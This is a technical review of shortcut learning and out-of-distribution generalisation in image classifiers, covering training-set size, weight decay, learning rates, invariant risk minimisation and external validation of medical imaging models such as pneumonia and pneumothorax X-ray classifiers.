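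A feature can be more available to a network because it takes up more of the image. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In photographs, the background usually covers more of the image than the object does. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

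A shortcut may also do no harm because it is too hard to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, joined pairs of small images, one above the other. The lower image was the core feature, and the upper one was a shortcut that always agreed with the label in training. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs, then tested it with the upper image blanked out. When the core feature was an item of clothing and the shortcut was a photograph of an airplane or a car, accuracy was 99.0%. When the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1, accuracy was 50.8%, no better than guessing. With the shortcut intact, both networks scored above 99%.

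Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by how many layers a network needs before its classification of an image settles. The clothing (the core feature) took 3.9 layers on average, the photographs 6.8 and the digits 2.2, so the network ignored the photographs as a shortcut but relied on the digits, which were easier than the clothing. Neither training set had any minority examples, so the shortcut was equally correlated with the label in both, and only its difficulty differed.

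### Weight decay and the time it takes to drop a shortcut

Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this explains when networks abandon shortcuts. They assume that a network first reaches a shortcut solution with a large squared norm V₁, and that a solution based on core features exists with a smaller squared norm V₂. Weight decay then moves the network from one to the other in a time proportional to

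(1/(ηλ)) · ln(V₁/V₂)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a tenfold difference in squared norm, this gives about 23,000 updates. In batches of 100, that is 46 epochs with 50,000 training images but 460 with 5,000. A sweep that fixes the number of epochs could therefore end before a network trained on the small set stops relying on the shortcut.

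Truong and Truong assume that the shortcut solution has the larger norm, whereas the Gaussian model implies that it has the smaller norm when the sample is small. The two could still be compatible, because in the Gaussian model the shortcut solution comes to have the larger norm once there are enough minority examples to memorise. Weight decay might then push a network towards core features in large training sets and towards shortcuts in small ones. Truong and Truong do not test this, and part of their argument for why training reaches the shortcut first relies on the shortcut having the smaller norm, which contradicts their main assumption.

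The experimental support is also weak. On CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders as a shortcut, the predicted relation between delay and weight decay did not hold. With the basic network, accuracy on images without borders was 58–69% under weak weight decay and 55–58% at the intermediate strengths that the theory predicted would help. A ResNet-18 did peak at an intermediate strength, reaching 78.1%, compared with 73.9% for weaker decay and 74.7% for stronger decay. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 10% at every strength. Truong and Truong attribute the Waterbirds result to shortcut and core features that do not separate cleanly by norm. If they are right, the theory does not cover one of the standard examples of a shortcut.

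### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that training settings matter. They trained networks at different learning rates, in most cases until the network classified every training image correctly, and tested them on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the class. On coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and 2.5% of the training images were minority examples, a ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% depending on the learning rate. The accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-50, ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% on pairs of digits in which the brighter digit was the shortcut. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable.

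The effect was smaller in other cases. It was about three points for a simple network on the coloured digits. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for a pre-trained transformer ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

Barsbey and colleagues explain the benefit of a high learning rate by its effect on the loss early in training, when the network relies on the shortcut. The network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on the minority examples it gets wrong. Suppose a batch contains 95 majority examples with a margin of 2 and five minority examples with a margin of −2. The minority examples account for 47% of the total logistic loss. If all the scores triple, the minority examples' share rises to 99%. The next updates then mainly correct the minority examples, as if the engineer had given them extra weight, and this breaks up the parts of the network that rely on the shortcut.

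In their experiments, final accuracy correlated strongly with the highest share of the loss that came from minority examples at any point in training. They do not consider this a complete explanation.

This result implies that learning-rate tuning can confound a sample-size sweep. If a team picks the learning rate at each size by ID accuracy and happens to choose lower rates for the small sets, OOD accuracy could fall much faster than ID accuracy because of the lower rates rather than the missing images. Repeating the runs at the smallest sizes with several learning rates would show how much the learning rate contributes.

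### How far does the linear theory carry over?

The linear theory correctly predicts some surprising behaviour of deep networks. Larger networks did worse on rare groups, giving those groups extra weight did little to help, and discarding most of the majority examples helped a lot. Memorisation probably contributes to this behaviour.

The learning-rate results are harder to explain by margin maximization. In logistic regression on separable data, training converges to the same maximum-margin direction at any small enough learning rate. The deep networks in the learning-rate study also fitted all their training images, yet their OOD accuracies differed by tens of points. Evidently, fitting the training set perfectly and tending towards small norms are not enough to determine which features a deep network uses. Many engineers also stop training long before a network could approach a maximum-margin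 solution.

Deep networks also learn their own features, so quantities in the threshold formula such as s²d and B have no fixed values, and nobody can use them to calculate how many images a ResNet needs. Pre-training changes these quantities as well. Suppose it doesn't affect the shortcut but makes the core signal 1.5 times as strong, which reduces the penalty for using the core signal from 1 to 1/1.5². The threshold in the example then falls from about 690 images to 180. If the core signal becomes as strong as the shortcut, the threshold disappears. This might be why the fine-tuning results described earlier showed no clear transition, but it is only a guess.

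A direct test would vary the number of minority examples and the total number of images separately. On Waterbirds, researchers could train one network on 1,000 random images, which would include about 50 minority examples, and another on all 240 or so minority examples plus 760 others. If the difficulty of memorising exceptions determines which features a network uses, the second network should have a worst-group accuracy at least as high as one trained on all 4,795 images. If it does no better than the first, the number of images matters for some other reason. None of the deep-network experiments described here made this comparison. Sagawa and colleagues came closest with their balanced subset, which kept the whole of the smallest group but changed the proportions of all the others.

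## Which failures would more data not cure?

If every waterbird in a training set appears over water and every landbird over land, more photographs of the same kind can't show whether the labels refer to the bird or the background, however many are added.

If the bird always matches the label, a large enough training set solves this problem because it will include a few exceptions, images whose background doesn't match the label. But if some labels are wrong too, neither feature always matches. The exceptions then show which feature matches the label more often in this dataset, but not which one will still work elsewhere.

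OOD accuracy can also be low because the training set is too small, either for the training method in use or for any method. In the first case, another method would find the core feature in the same images. In the second, noise still hides the evidence.

### The same images, two training methods

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, ran sweeps that help distinguish these causes. They trained a classifier to predict whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The digit's colour matched the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

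In one version, all labels were correct. In another, a random quarter were wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time and colour about 85% of the time. Only the shape was equally reliable in both environments.

The researchers compared standard training on the pooled images with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM penalises the classifier when adjusting its output to one environment would lower the loss there, which tends to happen if the classifier relies on colour. The table shows OOD accuracy, averaged over ten runs of a small network.

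| n (images) | Correct labels, standard | Correct labels, IRM | Noisy labels, standard | Noisy labels, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| 5,000 | 76.1% | 71.2% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| 10,000 | 84.2% | 85.2% | 25.3% | 39.6% |
| 30,000 | 90.1% | 88.8% | 30.1% | 50.4% |
| 60,000 | 91.9% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 67.2% |

With correct labels, more images fixed most of the failure for both standard training and IRM. With noisy labels, standard training remained far below the 75% accuracy achievable from shape alone, while IRM came within eight points of it. The 60,000 images therefore contained enough evidence to learn shape, but standard training did not use it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for a family of linear models, standard training keeps this bias even with unlimited data.

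Both methods failed with 5,000 noisy images. That could mean there were too few images for any method, but testing two methods is not enough to establish this. IRM also did much worse in a third version, where colour was tied to the labelling errors, reaching 55.1% with 60,000 images, barely better than guessing.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even with unlimited images from each environment if there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear model, IRM finds the core features only if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Two environments are enough for one shortcut such as colour, but ten independent shortcuts require eleven. With too few environments, a classifier that uses only shortcuts can have a lower training loss than the best classifier that uses only core features.

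### A critical sample size

How many images any method would need depends on how much the environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derive a formula for this in a simplified model. Each example is a list of d numbers. The core features occupy k of the d dimensions, possibly as combinations of the listed numbers, and shortcuts occupy the other d − k. The learner has to work out which k dimensions are the core ones. The critical number of examples per environment is

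n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

Here |E| is the number of environments, and C is a constant that depends on the noise and on how the environments differ. The product k(d − k) counts the independent numbers needed to describe a k-dimensional space inside a d-dimensional one. For example, a line through the origin of a plane has k = 1 and d = 2, so it takes 1 · (2 − 1) = 1 number to describe, which is its angle.

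The separation γ measures how much the shortcut features differ across environments when the core features are held fixed. For each value of the core features, one averages each shortcut feature within each environment and finds the largest difference between any two environments. γ is the root mean square of these differences over all values of the core features. In this model, environments differ only in how strongly each shortcut follows the label, so γ is large when the shortcut correlations differ widely between environments.

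The square comes from sampling error, since detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples. With d = 100, k = 5 and four environments (|E| = 4), k(d − k)/|E| = 5 · 95/4 ≈ 119.

| γ | Critical examples per environment | Total over four environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 · C | 475 · C |
| 0.5 | 475 · C | 1,900 · C |
| 0.25 | 1,900 · C | 7,600 · C |

These figures show only how the requirement scales. Nobody knows C for a real dataset, and four environments are too few to meet the theorem's conditions, because the differences among them can point in at most three independent directions. Exposing all 95 shortcut dimensions takes at least 96 environments.

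The total, C · k(d − k)/γ², does not depend on the number of environments. For a given γ and C, adding a hospital lets each hospital supply fewer images but does not reduce the total. Finding hospitals that differ more reduces the total.

Zhou and colleagues prove that with fewer than n*/2 training examples, every method has a large error on some problems of this kind, however much computing it uses. With more than 2n*, at least one method has a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The transition is in how well any learner can locate the core features.

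If the shortcuts behave identically in every environment, γ is 0 and the required sample size is infinite. All the environments then have the same joint distribution of features and labels, so every candidate set of k dimensions looks equally stable, and comparing environments cannot identify the core features. Outside knowledge, such as an outline of the bird in each photograph, could still identify them.

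A large γ is no guarantee either, because it measures only the shortcut that varies most. If three hospitals use very different stains but the same scanner, their images could reveal a shortcut based on the stain but not one based on the scanner.

### Enough data but not enough computing

Even when the data contain enough information to identify the core features, finding them may take too long. If five of 100 listed features are core, an exhaustive search has to check about 75 million sets of five. The number of sets grows so fast with the numbers of listed and core features that the search soon becomes impractical.

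Zhou and colleagues construct problems that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. No fast algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can solve them with that many examples if a certain other search problem is hard, which the paper assumes rather than proves. This assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, but it does not follow from known results about that problem. They stress that the result covers specially built worst cases, not typical datasets.

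In experiments on synthetic data with 20 features, four of them core, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. In such a case, a larger training set makes up for a weaker algorithm.

More data may not cure a failure when the obstacle is computation. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any useful linear predictor is the same in two environments. A fast algorithm for this task would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The proof assumes the learner has the exact correlations in both environments, as it would with unlimited data, so extra examples would not help in the worst case. They also describe a fast method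 that works when the variables have additional structure.

### Does the formula describe real images?

Zhou and colleagues' statistical theory assumes that all features are Gaussian and that the label is a number equal to a weighted sum of core features plus noise. It also assumes that the core features have the same distribution everywhere, so it doesn't cover a hospital whose patients have more advanced tumours. The theory doesn't describe how a deep network builds features from pixels, so an engineer can't determine d, k or C from a set of photographs.

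The image experiments partly agree with the theory. The experiments on coloured digits, with γ set to about 0.4, compared standard training and IRM against a network that saw the digits in grey and so could not use colour.

| n (images) | Standard training | IRM | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

The gap in OOD accuracy between standard training and the grey-image network shrank from 13 points to three. Standard training gained 21 points, but about half of that gain would probably have occurred without any colour shortcut, since the grey-image network gained 11. Standard training did far better here than on Ahuja and colleagues' noisy digits. Shape was a much more reliable guide to the label in this version, as the grey-image network's 93% accuracy shows.

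At γ = 0 and 2,000 images, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 54%, compared with 76% at γ = 0.8. This fits the theory, but the researchers report γ = 0 at only one training-set size, so the experiment can't show whether more images would help. IRM reached 61% at γ = 0, even though comparing the environments should reveal nothing there, so something outside the theory evidently also affects the result.

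Their tests on Waterbirds and CelebA are weaker evidence about separation. For the "high diversity" condition, they reduced the shared bias from 0.9 to 0.0, which makes the environments more informative but also makes the shortcut less useful in training. The worst-group accuracy of standard training rose from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds, but removing the bias should produce a large gain on its own.

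They also varied the number of Waterbirds images. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is a training method that puts extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss.

| n (images) | Standard training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 68% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 74% | 79% | 82% |
| 10,000 or more | 79% | 83% | 85% |

More images helped all three methods, but standard training needed about 5,000 to match the worst-group accuracy that group DRO reached with 1,000. Part of standard training's failure at 1,000 images was therefore specific to the method. The standard Waterbirds training set has only 4,795 images, so these experiments must have used a different version of the dataset. The researchers do not report average accuracy for the same runs, so it is unclear whether worst-group accuracy rose faster than ID accuracy.

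### Using a shortcut is not yet failing

A network can learn a shortcut without failing an OOD test. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows this with a model small enough to solve exactly. The label, the core feature and the shortcut each take the value +1 or −1. The core feature matches the label with probability (1 + c)/2, and the shortcut matches it with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The strength c is the same in all "families" of data, which play the role of environments, but ρ varies between them.

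The learner is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Three things can happen to it, each under a different condition:

- Attraction: if the core feature is perfect (c = 1) and ρ is positive on average in training, the shortcut gets some weight, but always less than the core feature. The classifier makes no errors in any family. A reversed shortcut only makes it less confident.
- Adoption: if the core feature is noisy and the average training ρ is greater than c, the shortcut gets the larger weight. The classifier then follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree.
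- Failure: a classifier that has adopted the shortcut does worse than the core feature alone only if ρ in the test family is below c. It does worse than guessing only if ρ is below 0.

In Li's main example, c is 0.55, so the core feature is right 77.5% of the time. The average training ρ is 0.80, so the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training, and the classifier adopts it. In a test family with ρ = 0.70, the classifier's error is 15%, lower than the core feature's 22.5%. In a family with ρ = −0.30, its error is 65%. A team that tested only on the first family would conclude that the classifier generalises well.

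More training data makes this failure more certain. The probabilities above are enough to calculate the average accuracy of a simpler learner that picks whichever feature makes fewer errors on the training set and chooses at random if they tie.

| n | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, ρ = 0.70 | OOD accuracy, ρ = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 84% | 41% |
| 100 | 90% | 85% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 85% | 35% |

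With 20 examples, the learner picks the core feature by luck about 14% of the time, and with 100 it almost never does. Shrinking this training set would therefore slightly improve accuracy in the family where the shortcut reverses. The model has only two features, with independent errors, and nothing to memorise, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a deep network.

### When test images lie too far from the training images

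The failures so far involve a shortcut, but extra images may also fail to help when the test images look too different from the training images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, trained small convolutional networks on increasingly large samples from two sources and tested them on a third.

In one experiment on Rotated CIFAR-10, the networks learned to tell birds from cats in upright photographs and in photographs turned by 60°. The researchers then tested them on photographs turned by 30° to 150°. Error fell as n grew for small rotations, but for large ones such as 135° it stayed high and even rose over some ranges of n.

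On DomainNet, the networks trained on pictures in two styles, such as paintings and sketches, and classified 40 kinds of object in a third. As the training set grew, error fell clearly for some combinations of styles and barely for others. These tests used 25 images per class and only three runs, so small changes in the curves may be noise. Error fell steadily, however, when the researchers trained on the CIFAR-10 part of CINIC-10 and tested on its ImageNet part, or the reverse. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 sweeps in *Accuracy on the Line*.

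Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with an upper bound on the error in a new environment. The bound adds the average error in the training environments to several other terms, including δ, the distance from the new environment to the nearest mixture of training environments. More images lower the average training error but leave δ unchanged.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. An upper bound limits how high the error can be but does not imply that it will be high. Also, a mixture of photographs that are upright or turned by 60° contains none turned by 30°, so the good results at 30° do not follow from 30° being between 0° and 60°. The network must have learned something that carries over to intermediate angles.

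Pre-training on the ImageNet images in CINIC-10 greatly reduced the error on photographs rotated by 135° when n was small, but the error then rose as n grew. Random crops and flips of the training images hurt at small n but helped at large n. The high error at 135° therefore did not come entirely from limits in the labelled images.

### New sources of images

When test images lie outside what the training sources cover, adding images from a new source may help even if adding more from the existing sources does not. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) reports experiments that varied the number of training sources for a pre-trained ResNet-18 on three datasets. Adding sources generally narrowed the gap between error on the unseen source and error on the training images, except for photographs in PACS and clip art in Office-Home. The extra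 sources probably also brought extra images, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat the number of environments as a separate sample size. They assume that some classifier works reasonably well in every environment and ask how many randomly chosen environments a learner needs to find a classifier that works in nearly all environments. That number can be small if the environments are alike, even for a complex classifier.

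More images from the same hospitals can't make up for having too few hospitals. Suppose a shortcut fails at one hospital in ten. If three training hospitals are chosen at random, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that the shortcut works at all of them, whether each supplies a hundred patches or 100,000. It takes 29 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%.

### What each cause predicts for a sweep

The three causes should produce different patterns when a team varies the training set size n with several training methods. A classifier can have high in-distribution accuracy when any of the three causes is present.

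| Cause | OOD accuracy as n grows | Other methods on the same images | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few images for this learner | Low, and either flat or rising late | At least one does clearly better | A different method, and sometimes more images |
| Too few images for any learner | Low up to a threshold, then rising for suitable methods | None does well below the threshold | More images, or environments that differ more |
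| Core feature not identified | Levels off at a low value, or falls | None does reliably better without outside knowledge | New environments or exceptions, or labels for the shortcut |

Cutting an existing dataset may do little extra harm if the data never identified the core feature, because OOD accuracy was already low with the full set. If the full set is just above the critical size, cutting it can cause a transition. The theory predicts that halving γ quadruples the number of images at which this transition occurs. Repeating the whole sweep on coloured digits at several values of γ could test this.

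If OOD accuracy stays flat as the training set grows under one method, another method may still improve with more data. On Ahuja and colleagues' noisy digits, the curve for standard training suggests that the core feature can't be identified from the data, and only the IRM results show that it can. Both curves would have looked flat if the sweep had stopped at 5,000 images. Low OOD accuracy at the largest available n therefore can't prove that more images would never help. Proving that requires an argument about the source of the data, for example that the shortcut agrees with the label equally often at every hospital.

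A team that suspects a particular shortcut can also repeat the sweep with the shortcut removed, as Zhou and colleagues did with grey digits. If the network then does well on the OOD test at the same n, it had enough images to learn the core feature but relied on the shortcut instead. If it still does badly, there may be too few images to learn the core feature, or the test images may differ in some other way.

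## What do sweeps in medical imaging show?

Medicine is the main applied case because labelled images are scarce and classifiers are often trained at one hospital and used at another. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, reports a median of only 460 patients per study. In the published sweeps that test on images from elsewhere, more training data improves the results. But most of these sweeps lack matching results for the training hospital, so they can't show whether the gap between results there and elsewhere grows as the training set shrinks.

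### What AUC measures

Medical studies often report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is how often a classifier scores an image with the disease above one without it. Suppose two X-rays with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an X-ray that shows pneumonia with one that doesn't, and the one with pneumonia scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

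Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend directly on how common the disease is, which makes hospitals easier to compare. It also doesn't depend on the threshold above which a hospital treats a score as positive. If a new scanner adds 0.2 to every score, AUC stays the same, but a hospital that keeps its old threshold will get more false alarms.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to detect pneumonia, and no NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

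| Source of training X-rays | Internal test | Other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | – | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

External AUC was significantly lower than internal AUC in three of the five comparisons. Both exceptions were at Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia and the intervals were wide.

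The internal AUC of 0.931 is misleading. On each hospital's X-rays separately, the same model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The pooled figure is higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it comes from NIH. A classifier can order these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. If it guesses on the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 from a rule that used only the hospital's pneumonia rate. They also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources.

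They then tested whether this shortcut affects the gap. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5% but different rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
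| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.258 with the number of patients held fixed, so a large gap does not necessarily mean there was too little data. Most of the widening came from a rise in internal AUC. AUC at Indiana fell by a smaller amount, from 0.732 to 0.641, and the intervals around those two figures overlap. Removing whole hospitals in a sweep could change the gap in the same way, because it also changes how well the hospital predicts the disease.

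### How common are losses at other hospitals?

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found that 70 of the 86 algorithms they reviewed (81%) performed worse on external data than on internal data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the differences were due to chance, about half the algorithms would have done worse, so 81% suggests a real and widespread loss. However, the external datasets were typically smaller than the internal ones, and Yu and colleagues could not rule out publication bias. They also warn that a higher external score may come from leaked data or an unrepresentative test set.

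They found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop. This is weak evidence about training-set size because the algorithms also differed in disease, type of scan and performance measure. Only a sweep that retrains one model on less data holds those factors fixed.

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a smaller typical loss in six studies of CT and MRI scans, with a median AUC drop of about 0.03. In the smallest study, a neck-fracture detector had similar sensitivity (the share of fractures it found) internally and externally, at 85% and 86%, but its specificity (the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly cleared) fell from 94% to 70%. Suleman and colleagues observed that this was the largest loss of specificity, and that gaps were smaller in studies with larger training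 groups from several centres. However, the external patients in the neck-fracture study were older people with injuries, so the change of patients could explain the loss just as well as the study's small size.

Chest X-ray models perform worse on collections they weren't trained on, even when the X-ray beam always travels in the same direction. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections and tested them on all four, using only X-rays taken from back to front. Performance fell substantially on the other collections, especially in F1 and in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises what share of a classifier's positive results are correct as the threshold varies.

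Some of the fall in AUPRC may be due to how rare a disease is in the test set rather than how unfamiliar the images are. A classifier that guesses has an AUPRC equal to the share of images with the disease, so rare diseases give low values. Pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung, accounted for 10.3% of the images that Rafferty and colleagues kept from the CheXpert collection, but only 0.2% (48 of 20,817) of those from PadChest. A test set with a tenth of PadChest's patients would contain about five cases.

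Differences in labelling can lower external scores too. If two hospitals label the same finding differently, a classifier trained at one can read an image from the other correctly and still be marked wrong. Software had labelled one X-ray as pneumonia although the radiologist had reported no sign of it, and two radiologists who checked a sample of the public labels disagreed with many of them.

### Sweeps tested on outside images

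In a large 2022 sweep on pneumothorax, researchers merged the public NIH collection ChestX-ray14 with CheXpert and trained three networks on between 2,000 and about 291,000 of the X-rays. They tested every model on 525 X-rays from emergency departments outside the training data. AUC rose quickly up to 20,000 training images and more slowly after that.

| Network | AUC with 20,000 images | AUC with 291,000 images |
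|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The researchers describe this as a point of diminishing returns. Each added image helps less beyond it, but the total gain is still large. For ResNet-50, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 14% to 5%. The choice of network mattered about as much as the amount of data, since EfficientNet did almost as well with 20,000 images as DenseNet-121 did with 291,000.

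The learning curves cover only AUC on external X-rays, so they show that a small training set lowers external AUC but not that it lowers external AUC more than internal AUC. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ResNet-50's internal AUC rose from 0.88 with 20,000 images to 0.97 with 291,000. Given its external results, the gap between internal and external AUC would be 0.02 at both sizes. If internal AUC had instead risen from 0.95 to 0.97, the same external results would give a gap of 0.09 with 20,000 images and 0.02 with 291,000.

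A sweep on three-dimensional eye scans has the same limitation. *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy* reports tests on an outside dataset after training on increasing numbers of scans from Hadassah. With 1,087 scans, AUC was 0.85 (95% interval 0.83–0.88) and seemed to have levelled off, but it improved significantly with all of the roughly 3,300 available training scans. A sweep that stopped at 1,087 scans would have underestimated the value of more data.

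Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Tissue-Specific Modeling of Pathology Images Predicts Response in HER2+ Breast Cancer*, predicted whether drug treatment before surgery would eliminate a patient's invasive cancer. They trained on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the data from 85 patients at Yale and tested on 62 patients from another dataset. AUC on these 62 patients rose with the size of the training set for each of the five tissue types they modelled. For stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumour, it was 0.700 with 20% of the data and 0.907 in the main experiment.

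The 0.700 came from training on 20% of 85 patients, which is only 17, and it is lower than the 0.757 that a model using clinical information without images reached in the main experiment. Cui and colleagues nevertheless take it as a sign that the method works with little data. A standard approximation for 62 test patients gives 95% intervals of about 0.57 to 0.83 around 0.700 and 0.83 to 0.98 around 0.907. These intervals do not account for how the 0.700 might change with a different 17 training patients. The 0.907 is probably too high as well, because stroma was the best of five tissue types on the same 62 patients.

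The sweep also provides little evidence about deep image classifiers, because the stroma model combined only two scores from a deep network with 91 measurements of tissue arrangement and six clinical variables. Those two scores alone gave an external AUC of 0.596 in the main experiment. Cui and colleagues tested the models trained on less data only on external patients, so this sweep has no internal curve either.

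*Segment anything in medical images* reports that performance improved significantly on both internal and external images as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 and then to over a million images. However, the task was outlining organs and tumours, and improvement on both tests doesn't by itself show that performance rose at the same rate on each. For classification, the closest medical comparison is still the fine-tuning of CLIP on Camelyon17, where ID and OOD accuracy fell by similar amounts. The sweeps by Sgarro and colleagues and by Nechaev and colleagues had no external test images.

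### Images, patients or hospitals?

Ten X-rays of one patient usually contain less new information than X-rays of ten patients. For estimating an average, statisticians approximate the number of independent images by

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of images per patient and r is the correlation between images of the same patient. With 10,000 images, ten per patient and r = 0.5, n_eff is about 1,800. Training a network is not the same as estimating an average, so this is only a rough guide to how much a training set is worth, but it shows how misleading an image count can be.

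In the pneumothorax sweep, for example, the two source collections cover about 96,000 patients, so most patients have several X-rays. A random 20,000 images would come from fewer than 20,000 patients. Going from 20,000 to 291,000 images multiplies the number of images by about 15, but the number of patients by probably only five to seven.

The right unit for measuring training-set size depends on where the classifier will be used. A hospital diagnosing its own future patients should count patients, as in *Effects of deep learning on radiologists’ and radiology residents’ performance*, a study of oesophageal cancer on CT scans. Performance on the validation set tended to rise with the number of training patients, but less clearly above 150. If other hospitals will use the classifier, its developers should also count hospitals, because more patients from one hospital add no new scanners or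 local routines.

Researchers can separate the effects of patient count and hospital count by varying the number of hospitals while keeping the number of patients fixed. *A deep learning model to generate synthetic CT for prostate MR-only radiotherapy* describes such a design for a task other than classification. The researchers always trained on 24 patients, with all of them from one centre, 12 from each of two, or eight from each of three.

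Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on classifiers in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, but kept the number of training images fixed. They trained on 60,000 X-rays from one collection or 15,000 from each of four, then tested on a collection not used in training. The table shows AUC for a ResNet-50, averaged over six findings and a "no abnormality" label.

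| Test collection | 60,000 X-rays from one collection, worst to best | 15,000 X-rays from each of four |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 0.846–0.869 | 0.870 |
| ChestX-ray14, US | 0.707–0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert, US | 0.730–0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR, US | 0.745–0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.804–0.824 | 0.828 |

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that external performance depends more on the diversity of the training data, and internal performance more on its size. Their results support the claim about external performance only modestly. The model trained on four collections beat the average single-collection model in every comparison, by 0.001 to 0.015. But the best single-collection model always beat the four-collection model or came within 0.004 of it, and was better by 0.020 on CheXpert.

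How closely the training data resemble the test hospital's may matter more than the number of sources. CheXpert was the best single source for MIMIC-CXR, and MIMIC-CXR was the best for CheXpert. The same software labelled both collections, and most of their X-rays were front-to-back views, unlike those in the other three collections. A team that doesn't know which source will resemble its future hospitals would still be safer training on a mixture.

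The training method also differed. For the four-collection models, the researchers used federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the network on its own images and a central server combines the copies. Ordinary training on all 60,000 images together might have given a different result.

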